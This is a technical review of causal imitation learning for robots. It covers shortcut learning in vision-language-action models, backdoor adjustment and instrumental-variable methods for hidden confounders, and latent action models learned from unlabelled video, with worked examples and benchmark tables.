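Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Developers usually build them from models trained on large amounts of text and images, but they still rely on misleading inputs. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that combined positions and colours in ways the models hadn't seen in training. The robot model GR00T-N1.6 followed every instruction about position but only 5 per cent of those about colour. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the model must have consistently followed a wrong rule. It had linked the word "red" to a movement, such as moving down, without checking where the red object was.

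Other models barely use the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why training permits this. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the extra uncertainty about the action when a policy ignores the instruction, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the image. Suppose a kitchen scene comes with one of two instructions, and the image identifies the right one 99 per cent of the time. Ignoring the instruction then adds at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty per prediction, so training does little to make the policy use it. *LangForce* (2026) calls this the "vision shortcut". To counter it, the method compares the policy during training with a version that sees only the image, and encourages actions that depend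 on the instruction.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that susceptibility varies substantially between pretrained models trained on the same demonstrations, so the training data don't fully determine how badly a model is affected. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict features of future scenes that stay the same when the appearance changes. It succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, for instance by moving the camera. This was 11.4 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. Some of the remaining failures may have come from difficulty with unfamiliar images and not from causal confusion.

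GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did much better on part of the same benchmark. Guo and colleagues chose three LIBERO-Plus tasks on which a vision-language-action model called π0.5 did especially badly. On one of them, putting a mug in a microwave, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time without correction, and 99.6 per cent once its prompt included a record of the operator's takeovers. On a task from another benchmark, attaching a camera to a tripod, the same kind of prompt raised its success rate from 0 to 50 per cent. Guo and colleagues didn't train it on demonstrations of these tasks, which may be why it avoided the shortcuts that cloned policies learn. But it works by choosing occasional target positions for the gripper, and Guo and colleagues found that corrections in the prompt couldn't give it the continuous control that fine manipulation needs.

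## Imitating a demonstrator who sees more than the learner

A learner may lack an input that the demonstrator relied on. Most of the cloned policies in the last section had every input their demonstrators used, but went wrong because they also relied on something else. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of highway traffic filmed from drones. A drone records the speed and position of each car, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers watch when deciding how fast to go. Unlike the dashboard light in the last section, these tail lights are a cause of the driver's actions, so the policy needs the missing information.

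### A perfect clone with half the score

Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem to variables that are each 0 or 1. Z stands for what the drone records about speeds and positions, L for the tail light, X for the driver's action and Y for how well the drive goes, which nobody records. Z and a background factor U are independent coin tosses. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Then

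L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The driver thus takes action 1 when Z and L match and action 0 when they differ. All four combinations of Z and L are equally likely.

| Z (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Driver's action X | Driver's score Y | Score for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The driver always scores 1, but in the drone's record X is 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1. A perfect clone therefore chooses X at random, matches the driver half the time, and scores 0.5 on average. No other policy based on Z does better, because Z carries no information about the light. The driver is already optimal and the clone already reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly, so a better driver or more film wouldn't help.

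Real traffic is less misleading, since a car that brakes also slows down and the drone can record that. The example shows what could happen when the recording contains no such clue.

### When a learner can match the demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues ask when a learner can be sure of avoiding this outcome. They assume the learner has the recordings, a causal graph that includes the hidden variables, and a list of the variables its policy may use. They call the demonstrator's performance "imitable" if the recordings determine a policy that produces the demonstrator's distribution of rewards in every world that fits the graph.

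Their test for this is the π-backdoor criterion. Removing all the arrows that lead out of the action X leaves only the paths between X and the reward Y that come from something other than the effect of X. The criterion holds if some set of permitted inputs blocks all of these paths. Such a set is called an adjustment set.

Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the path until we condition on it. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but once we know that the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. Conditioning on an effect of such a variable can also open the path.

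If z is an adjustment set, the learner can clone the demonstrator using only those inputs, so that its policy is P(x | z). The reward then has the right distribution:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(x | z) P(z) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(x | z) P(z) = P(y)

where the sums run over all values of x and z. The second step replaces do(x) with x, which is allowed because, once z is known, the demonstrator's choice carries no further information about the other causes of the reward. The learner never has to work out P(y | x, z), which it couldn't do anyway without a record of the rewards.

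Zhang and colleagues also prove that the criterion is necessary. If no adjustment set exists, there is always a world that fits the graph but gives the learner no reliable way to match the demonstrator. The exclusive-or example is such a world. The criterion is necessary only for a guarantee, so a clone might still do well in a more favorable world with the same graph.

On the highway, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the outcome. The learner can't condition on L, so the path X ← L → Y stays open and the criterion fails. Now suppose the light affects the outcome only through the driver's action. Without the arrow from L to Y, the only remaining path is X ← L ← Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. The clone still can't observe the light, but it can now do as well as the driver by choosing actions at random with the right frequencies.

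Adding an input can also break a policy that works. In another version of the highway example, the drone records whether the car on the left brakes. The tail light affects that car's braking too, as does the weather, which also affects the outcome. The left car's braking is thus a head-to-head variable, and a policy that uses it opens a path from the action to the outcome through the tail light and the weather. Zhang and colleagues simulated this case and measured the distance between each policy's reward distribution and the driver's, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a policy that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car's braking.

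A learner doesn't always need to sense everything the demonstrator senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't hear. In this example, the horns depend only on the traffic in front, behind and to the side. A car with cameras on all sides can work out from the traffic what the driver would have heard, and match the driver exactly. Without side cameras, it scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

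### Imitating without predicting the reward

A learner can sometimes match a demonstrator without knowing what reward it will get. Suppose a gardener waters seedlings on days chosen without regard to the plants, and nobody records how they grow. A learner who waters equally often will get the same growth, but can't tell from the record whether the water helps.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the lift attendant's button really does open the door, and the score is 1 if the door is open when the lift is there or shut when it isn't, and 0 otherwise. The attendant can hear the lift, so he always scores 1. A deaf robot scores 0.5 on average whatever it does, because the lift is there half the time.

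If the record includes the door's position and the score, and the door occasionally sticks or opens by itself, the robot can work out how well it would score before it acts. An open door is always good when the attendant has pressed, because the lift is there, and always bad when she hasn't. She presses half the time, so forcing the door open would go well half the time, and so would keeping it shut. This calculation, known as front-door adjustment, predicts the robot's score accurately but doesn't give it a way to match the attendant's.

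Zhang and colleagues therefore treat imitability and identifiability as separate problems. Without an adjustment set, predicting an action's effect can still help with imitation. Sometimes a recorded variable, called a surrogate, carries all of the action's influence on the reward, and the learner can calculate how the action affects it. The learner then looks for a policy that makes the surrogate take each value as often as it did for the demonstrator. If the surrogate occurs 60 per cent of the time for the demonstrator, 80 per cent when the learner does X and 40 per cent when it doesn't, the learner should do X half the time. If it occurs 90 per cent of the time for the demonstrator, no mix of doing and not doing X can match it. Whether this works depends on the probabilities as well as the graph.

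### Several actions in a row

A mistake in one action can upset a later one, even if the learner copies the later one perfectly. Kumor and colleagues show this with two hidden coin tosses, U₁ and U₂. The demonstrator sees the first toss and does X₁ = U₁. The record then shows Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, and the demonstrator does X₂ = Z. The score is

Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

For the demonstrator, the expression in brackets is U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ U₂. Every toss appears twice and cancels, so the score is always 1. The learner can't see U₁ and has to guess the first action. If it then copies the second action exactly, the expression in brackets is its guess ⊕ U₁, which is 0 only when the guess is right, so the learner scores 0.5.

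This example satisfies an older criterion for sequences of actions, because the criterion doesn't account for the link between the demonstrator's two choices. Both choices depended on U₁, so the second suited the first. That link disappears when the learner makes the choices instead.

The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues detects the problem by checking the actions from last to first. The check starts by finding an adjustment set for the last action, then redraws the graph as if the learner were already taking that action, with arrows into it only from its adjustment set. It repeats this for each earlier action. In the coin example, Z is an adjustment set for X₂. In the redrawn graph, the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y connects X₁ to the reward. Only Z could block this path without affecting X₂, but Z isn't known until after the first action, so X₁ has no adjustment set.

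An action can also meet the criterion because it no longer affects the outcome. If a driver changes lane twice and only the final lane matters, a learner can get the first change wrong without affecting the outcome, as long as its second decision doesn't depend on the first. Kumor and colleagues prove that their criterion, like the one for single actions, is necessary and sufficient.

### Using knowledge of the reward to do better

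Matching the demonstrator is a modest aim if the demonstrator isn't very good. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues extended adjustment sets to inverse reinforcement learning. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe one resulting method, Causal GAIL, as a contest between a policy π and a second network D, called a discriminator:

min over π, max over D: E[log D(z, x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(z, x))]

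The first average is over the demonstrations and the second over the learner's own attempts. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the policy to make them indistinguishable. Both use only the action x and the variables z in the adjustment set, so training does not reward the policy for matching the demonstrator on a misleading input. Cloning compares actions one at a time, whereas this method also compares the situations the learner gets into.

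As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, a learner that also knows something about the form of the reward may find a policy that is consistently better than the demonstrator's. The learner can look for the policy with the best worst case over all the rewards that it considers possible:

min over π, max over R: (average R for the demonstrator − average R for π)

If this value is negative, the policy beats the demonstrator whichever of those rewards is the true one.

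Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted average of safety and speed, with unknown weights, and the driver averages 8 for safety and 6 for speed. A policy that averages 9 and 6.5 beats the driver by at least 0.5 whatever the weights are. One that averages 10 and 5 beats the driver only if safety has a weight of more than a third, so the learner should prefer the first policy. If any reward were possible, some rewards would penalise every departure from the driver's behaviour, and the learner could guarantee only that it would match the driver. The learner also has to know how a new policy would score on safety and speed, which requires either practice or another causal calculation.

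### A maze with a misleading compass

The early methods worked on short tasks with few variables. In July 2026, Tagor and colleagues tested these methods on longer tasks, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot has to find its way through a maze. A hidden wind pushes the ant around and also deflects its compass. The demonstrator knows which way the ant is facing, but the learner has only the compass. For the humanoid, earth tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass.

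The compass is a head-to-head variable on the path X ← orientation → compass ← wind → Y. A learner that uses the compass may find that the demonstrator tends to turn right when the needle points east, without detecting that the wind contributed to this pattern. If the ant follows the same rule after the wind changes, it walks into walls.

Tagor and colleagues also work out a smaller case exactly. A robot can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes succeed equally often. The demonstrator takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times out of three. The learner has a compass that shows which route the robot is facing, but wind reverses the reading. Later, the wind blows three quarters of the time.

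| Policy | Success in the original wind | Success in the stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone that uses the compass | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Always taking the route that the compass shows | 68.8% | 39.6% |

When the wind blows, a robot facing the sheltered route gets a compass reading of "exposed". A policy that follows the compass therefore takes the exposed route in two out of three windy trials, and fails each time it does. The compass still helps to predict the demonstrator's choice, because the demonstrator takes the sheltered route six times out of seven after a reading of "sheltered", compared with two times out of three overall.

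Covariate shift, which Spencer and colleagues argue explains most failures of cloning, doesn't explain this one. The robot makes a single decision, so errors can't accumulate, and the demonstrations cover every situation. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some situations more weight in training doesn't help, because it doesn't change which action the demonstrator takes most often in each situation.

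The sequential criterion was too slow for the mazes. Calculating it for 2,000 steps took more than four hours, and the adjustment sets grew with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead do the calculation for a short period and reuse the result as a sliding window over recent observations. They prove that this is correct if confounding reaches back no further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step. The window was 10 steps long for the ant and 2 for the humanoid. Performance dropped when they removed the ant's history or extended it to 100 steps.

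They then combined the adjustment sets with two existing methods. SQIL trains a policy by reinforcement learning on both the demonstrated steps, which get a reward of 1, and the learner's own steps, which get 0. IQ-Learn estimates the action values that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
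|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best method that used the misleading sensor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Causal cloning reached 88.9 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate in the first maze, 71.2 per cent in the second and 30.8 per cent in the third. Even with the right inputs, small errors added up over hundreds of steps. Causal GAIL did worse because it had to find a complete route by chance before the discriminator could provide any training signal for the later part.

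Tagor and colleagues report that their two new methods achieved 90 per cent of the demonstrator's success on average. That figure matches the success rates added up over all four mazes, so the easy mazes contribute most to it. In individual mazes, the new methods achieved between 43 and 114 per cent of the demonstrator's success rate. Both extremes come from the last maze, where the demonstrator nearly always failed. The new methods also trained in the maze for two million steps, whereas causal cloning learned only from recordings.

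When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the methods that used the compass did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes slightly better. Their performance collapsed only when the wind changed. Testing a policy under the same conditions as the demonstrations would therefore have missed the problem.

Leaving out the compass can lower the success rate. When Tagor and colleagues reduced its error to 15 per cent of the usual amount, ordinary GAIL reached the goal in the ant's medium maze 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for Causal GAIL. In the large maze, though, the best method that used the compass succeeded only 21.2 per cent of the time, while Causal SQIL succeeded 51.8 per cent of the time. A designer who expects conditions to stay much the same might reasonably keep a slightly faulty sensor for a short task.

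### Using the past as an instrument

Sometimes the demonstrator can't see the hidden variable either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. The wind keeps pushing the craft to the left, so in the recorded flight it is on the left and turning further left. A policy cloned from that recording may learn to steer left when the craft is already on the left.

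Economists deal with such problems by finding an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner might conclude that high prices attract customers. Fuel costs also change prices, but they don't affect how many people want to travel. The learner can therefore find out how prices affect sales by looking only at the price changes that come from fuel costs.

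For the quadcopter, Swamy and colleagues use an earlier position as the instrument. Suppose that the pilot always tries to steer back by half the craft's distance from the line. In a simplified version, let z be the earlier position, u the push of the wind, s = z + u the current position and a = −0.5s + u the recorded movement, with z and u independent and zero on average. Ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of

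−0.5 + var(u) / (var(z) + var(u))

If z and the wind u have equal variance, the slope is 0 and the clone never corrects its course. If the wind's variance is three times that of z, the slope is +0.25 and the clone steers away from the line. Using the earlier position z as an instrument gives E[za]/E[zs] = −0.5 in both cases, because the wind is unrelated to z and averages out.

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for nonlinear policies. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate new current states from each past state, and learns to predict the recorded actions from those. ResiduIL needs no simulator; it trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the past state, and adjusts the policy until the errors are no longer predictable. Both compared favourably with cloning on simulated control tasks.

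This approach doesn't need an adjustment set, but it assumes that the noise is short-lived and is added to the demonstrator's intended action. In Swamy and colleagues' basic model, the noise at each step affects two successive actions. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that performance fell significantly when it affected three. The previous state is then no longer independent of the noise, so the learner has to use an earlier state.

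Zeng and colleagues offer a way to find a suitable state from the data. For each candidate, they fit a policy whose errors average zero whatever the candidate's value, then test whether the errors are completely independent of the candidate. If they aren't, the candidate isn't a valid instrument. The test can't rule out any candidate when all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed, because fitting the policy removes any correlation between the errors and the candidate, and in this case uncorrelated variables are independent.

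In practice a demonstrator may see some of the hidden variables and miss others. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider airline staff who set profit margins with seasons and events in mind that the data leave out. Operating costs that the staff don't yet know also affect the final price, and here they count as noise. Let h_t be the whole history up to time t, and suppose that the noise is independent of anything k or more steps earlier. The learner looks for a policy π such that

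E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The older history h_{t−k} is the instrument that removes the noise, while the full history gives the policy clues about the season. The learned policy averages what the staff would do given those clues, so it can't fully match people who know the season. A policy that reads its own history may also treat its own actions as evidence of what the demonstrator knew, as language models can. Shao and colleagues report that their algorithm beat earlier causal methods in simulated pricing and robot control, but the user has to know k or an upper limit for it. A larger k is safer but makes the instrument weaker, because the distant past predicts the present less well.

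### Noisy measurements of what the demonstrator saw

The record may also contain poor measurements of the hidden variable. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, show how to use two such measurements, called proxies, in place of the variable itself. They ask what the demonstrator would do if somebody set the observed state to s without changing the hidden variable.

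Suppose a doctor treats only severely ill patients. The records don't mention severity, but they contain each patient's pulse now, their pulse an hour ago, and the result of a blood test that reads high for 80 per cent of severely ill patients and 20 per cent of the others. Consider the patients whose pulse is fast now.

| | Test reads high | Doctor treats |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse was also fast an hour ago | 74% | 90% |
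| Pulse was normal an hour ago | 56% | 60% |
| All patients in the hospital, if their pulse were set to fast | 38% | ? |

The 38 per cent is simply how often the test reads high in the whole hospital. Severity drives both columns, so they rise and fall together in a straight line. A drop of 18 points in the test goes with a drop of 30 points in treatment. Another drop of 18 points brings the test to 38 per cent and treatment to 30 per cent. This is the right answer, since the figures come from a hospital where 30 per cent of patients are severely ill. With more categories, the same calculation becomes

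P(a | do(s)) = P(a | z, s) × P(w | z, s)⁻¹ × P(w)

where w is the test, z is the earlier state and the first two terms are matrices.

The method assumes that the test depends only on severity, and that the earlier pulse affects treatment only through severity and the current pulse. The proxies must also be informative enough to separate the hidden conditions. If both groups of patients had the same rate of high tests, there would be no line to extend, and if the rates were close, small errors in them would cause large errors in the answer.

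Bo and Ghassami's policy then takes the action that the demonstrator would choose most often, which in this example is not to treat. This is odd for a patient with a fast pulse, who in this hospital is probably severely ill. A clone based only on the current pulse would treat, and would match the doctor's choice more often. Bo and Ghassami's analysis implies that, while conditions stay the same, no other policy based on the current state would match the doctor more often than this clone. Their policy makes sense if the link between pulse and severity is likely to change, for instance in another hospital, but the share of severely ill patients is unlikely to change.

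Bo and Ghassami tested their method on records of vital signs from intensive care. The records don't include what the doctors did, so they simulated the doctors, treating blood lactate as the hidden variable. When they changed the amount of noise in the learner's lactate measurements, a clone that used those measurements performed much worse, while their method remained stable. This result supports the calculation, but doesn't show that real doctors' decisions satisfy its assumptions.

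### Whether anybody knows the graph

Adjustment sets require a causal graph, which is often what the learner hoped to get from the demonstrations. Tagor and colleagues accept that the graph has to come from experts or other data, and that a single missing arrow can lead to a biased policy. They built the mazes for their experiments themselves, so they could give the causal methods the correct graph.

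In the exclusive-or example, the drone would record exactly the same data if the driver ignored the tail light and chose at random. The clone would match the random driver perfectly, so the learner needs information beyond the recordings to know which driver it is watching.

But this is a problem for every method of imitation. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary cloning is guaranteed to work if the learner sees everything that the demonstrator used and no hidden factor affects both the action and anything else. Anyone who clones without drawing a graph is in effect assuming that both conditions hold. Methods that use instruments or proxies don't need a complete graph, but calling an earlier position an instrument also assumes that certain arrows are missing, and these methods need further assumptions about the noise or the measurements.

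Engineers can draw the graph without knowing how strong any effect is or what form it takes, and they usually know which sensors their robot lacks. It is harder to be sure that a hidden variable does not affect the outcome, which matters because the criterion relies on the absence of arrows. When nobody can be sure, the cautious choice is to draw the arrow and check whether an adjustment set still exists. If none does, one option is to give up exact imitation and look for policies that are robust to what the data cannot determine, as Ruan and colleagues did in 2024 work mentioned by Shao and colleagues.

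A designer can use even a rough graph to decide what to change. For the car that can't detect horns, adding either a microphone or side cameras would be enough. If neither is possible, the designer can ask the demonstrator what they would do in particular situations. This removes noise like the wind from the recorded actions, but the answers may still depend on things the learner can't see.

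## Learning what actions do from video without action labels

A learner that has only a video can't question the demonstrator. Engineers still want to use video because there is so much of it. People have filmed themselves cooking, repairing things and playing games for years, whereas recording a robot's actions is slow. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that such recording typically requires experts to steer the robot remotely, as well as careful selection of the recordings and repeated calibration.

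A video doesn't record actions, only their visible effects. It may show a game character jump but not which key the player pressed, or a hand lift a cup but not how hard the fingers squeezed. Behaviour cloning therefore can't use such a recording directly. In 2022, a system called VPT addressed this by training a model on labelled gameplay to infer actions from the changes on screen, then using the model's predictions to label footage from the web. This method needs a good deal of labelled data at the start. Latent action models start with unlabelled video, inferring the unrecorded, or latent, actions from the changes they made, and need labels only at the end.

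### Compressing the change between two frames

Schmidt and Jiang introduced the most widely used version, called LAPO, in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). It trains two networks together. The inverse model h looks at the current frame o and the next frame o′ and compresses the change between them into a short code, z = h(o, o′). The forward model f gets the current frame and the code, and predicts the next frame. Training minimises the average of

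‖o′ − f(o, h(o, o′))‖²

which is the squared error of that prediction. The forward model never sees the next frame, so the code has to supply whatever the current frame doesn't already reveal. The code must also be small. If it had room for a whole image, the inverse model could put the next frame into it and the forward model could simply copy it out.

Suppose that a game character can step up, down, left or right through a maze, and nothing else on the screen ever moves. If only four codes are available, the best the two networks can do is use one for each direction. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out the full procedure:

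1. Train the inverse and forward models on unlabelled video.
2. Use the inverse model to give every moment of the video a code, and train a policy to predict the code from the current frame alone.
3. Use a small set of examples with known actions to train a decoder that turns codes into real actions.

The second step is behaviour cloning with codes in place of actions. Unlike the clone, the forward model can predict what would follow from a code that the demonstrator didn't choose. If the codes correspond to real actions, it is a model of what those actions cause.

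The codes don't always correspond to real actions. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, describes a code that means "left" in one situation and "right" in another. The forward model can still predict perfectly because the situation is also one of its inputs, but the decoder needs more labels to learn a different translation for each situation. The method also works poorly if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, because the forward model can then predict the next frame without any code, and the inverse model may give every action the same one.

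### A remote control or a faulty television

Even a varied demonstrator may not be enough to learn what actions do. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel sometimes changes. Somebody off camera may be using a remote control, or the set may be faulty and change channels by itself.

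If the channel changes half the time, at least three explanations fit:

- The viewer presses the button half the time, and the channel changes exactly when they press.
- The viewer presses half the time, and the channel changes three times in four after a press and one time in four without one.
- The button does nothing, and the set changes channel by itself half the time.

All three explanations predict a change half the time, so a longer recording of the same viewer can't tell them apart. The first two use the numbers from Schur's proof that one demonstrator isn't enough in general. This case is harder than the lift attendant example, where an observer could see the presses.

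Lachapelle proves that a latent action model can recover a single demonstrator's actions if what happens next doesn't depend on chance. The proof also assumes that different actions always have different effects, that those effects vary smoothly with the situation, and that the situations in which the demonstrator takes each action form one connected region that overlaps with the region for every other action. The result is consistent with Schur because the assumption about chance excludes the faulty set. If the set is faulty, the model will encode its random changes as if somebody had caused them.

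Different actions can also have the same visible effect. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares this to squaring a number, where 1 and −1 both give 1. On a television with only two channels, "channel up" and "channel down" do the same thing, so a video of the screen can't show which button the viewer pressed. A learner who only wants to change the channel can ignore the difference, but it will matter on a television with three channels.

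### Learning from viewers with different habits

Schur's solution is to use recordings of several people and keep track of who is in each one. If the channel changes equally often for everybody, the changes probably come from the set. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, and the sets are the same, the viewers must be doing something different. For viewer e, the probability of the next frame is

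P(o′ | o, e) = Σ P(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Each viewer has their own policy π_e, but the effects of the actions, P(o′ | o, a), are the same for all of them. This depends on what Schur calls the exclusion restriction, which says that once we know the current frame and the action, the viewer's identity tells us nothing more about the next frame. Identity then works much like an instrumental variable, except that nobody has recorded the action it influences.

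Many combinations of policies and effects can still produce the same recordings. Schur chooses the combination in which the actions' effects differ as little as possible. To measure this, we put the next-frame probabilities for each action into a column of a matrix T and calculate det(TᵀT), the squared volume that the columns span. This minimum-volume rule provably recovers the true effects and policies, apart from the names of the actions, if the learner knows how many actions there are, no action's effect is a weighted combination of the others', and the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered". Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) had proved the mathematical result that Schur builds on in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*.

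How different do the viewers have to be? Suppose there are two actions, pressing and waiting. The channel changes with probability 0.9 after a press and 0.1 after waiting. If one viewer always presses and another never does, their recordings show changes 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time, which are exactly the two numbers we want. Now suppose that one viewer presses 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Their channels change with probability

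0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Let p be the estimated chance of a change after a press and q the estimated chance after waiting. With two actions and two outcomes, the squared volume is (p − q)². Both observed rates must lie between q and p, so p must be at least 0.74 and q at most 0.26. The rule minimizes the gap between them, which gives p = 0.74 and q = 0.26.

| Viewers | Observed rates of change | Rule's estimate for pressing | Rule's estimate for waiting | Squared volume |
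|---|---|---|---|---|
| One always presses, one never does | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| One presses 80% of the time, one 20% | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the rule selects a wrong explanation, in which one viewer always presses the button, the other never does, and the button is less effective than it really is. The true explanation also fits the recordings, but the rule rejects it because its squared volume of 0.64 is larger than 0.23.

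These viewers don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its condition. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, point out that with two components, "sufficiently scattered" is equivalent to separability, which is a stricter condition in general. Here, separability requires one viewer who always presses and one who never does. Schur informally describes the "sufficiently scattered" condition as ruling out policies that are all small variations on one another. This makes it sound weaker than it is, since pressing 80 and 20 per cent of the time would seem to satisfy that description. For the full theorem, the condition must also hold in every situation, not just on average.

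If the exclusion restriction holds, comparing the two viewers still shows that pressing raises the chance of a change by at least 0.48. The minimum-volume rule turns this lower limit into an estimate.

With more actions, nobody has to stick to a single one. Suppose a remote has three buttons with clearly different effects, and each of six viewers presses one of them at every moment. The condition is met if each viewer ignores one button and splits their presses 80 to 20 between the other two, with a different combination for each viewer. But with k actions, every action still needs at least k − 1 demonstrators who never take it, and real people seldom avoid an action completely. Barbarino and colleagues add that when the condition is only just met, tiny errors in the measured probabilities can change the answer completely. They prove that recovery is reliable under a stricter version of the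 condition.

The exclusion restriction may be harder to satisfy than the diversity condition. Suppose two people have televisions but no remotes, and one's old television changes channel by itself 30 per cent of the time while the other's newer one does so 5 per cent of the time. The rule would produce two inferred actions, one much better at changing the channel than the other. People who post videos usually film in their own homes with their own things, so this problem is probably common in web videos.

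The restriction can also fail when the demonstrators respond to something the camera misses. Suppose the lift attendant's button is the only way to open the door, and it works only while the lift is there, which is half the time. The attendant presses it whenever the lift is there and at no other time, so she opens the door as often as somebody who presses constantly. If a third person never presses, the rule correctly estimates the average effect of pressing but leads to the wrong conclusion that the attendant presses constantly too.

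### How background motion gets into the code

In most videos, much of the change between frames is unrelated to the demonstrator's actions, such as trees moving, people walking past and the camera shaking. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the background, and the code is its only source of information about unpredictable background changes. Lee and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that, if the background varies unpredictably, the best possible code always contains some information about the next background.

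The code can end up describing the background instead of the action. Suppose the code is a single number, the demonstrator's movements contribute 1 unit of squared change to an average frame, and an unrelated tree contributes 4. A code that describes the tree leaves an error of 1, while a code that describes the movements leaves an error of 4, so training to reduce error favors the code that describes the tree. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Chuheng Zhang and colleagues which found that linear latent action models encode whatever varies most, regardless of its source.

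Lee and colleagues tested a larger model for this kind of leakage by swapping frames. They used recordings of a robot arm and edited copies in which a different robot makes the same movements. They gave the inverse model the original robot's current frame and the other robot's next frame, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original robot's current frame. The forward model's prediction looked like the other robot. If the code had contained only the movement, the forward model would have predicted the original robot's next frame.

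They measured the match between images in decibels (dB), where a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Compared with an ordinary prediction, the match with the original robot's true next frame fell by 7.3 dB, about five times the squared error. The match with the swapped frame was only 1.9 dB worse than when both models used the edited recording throughout, about one and a half times the squared error. The model predicted the edited recordings only 1.4 dB less accurately than the originals, so the edited robots weren't simply too unfamiliar for it.

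A robot doesn't change its body halfway through a real video, so the swap is more drastic than any change in ordinary footage. But the swap shows that the code can contain the appearance of the next frame and that the forward model will copy it.

### Keeping the background out

One remedy is to add a few action labels when training the inverse model, so that it also learns codes from which the true action can be recovered. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found that with moving backgrounds, LAPO did worse than behavioural cloning on the few labelled examples. Using those labels while learning the codes improved performance significantly.

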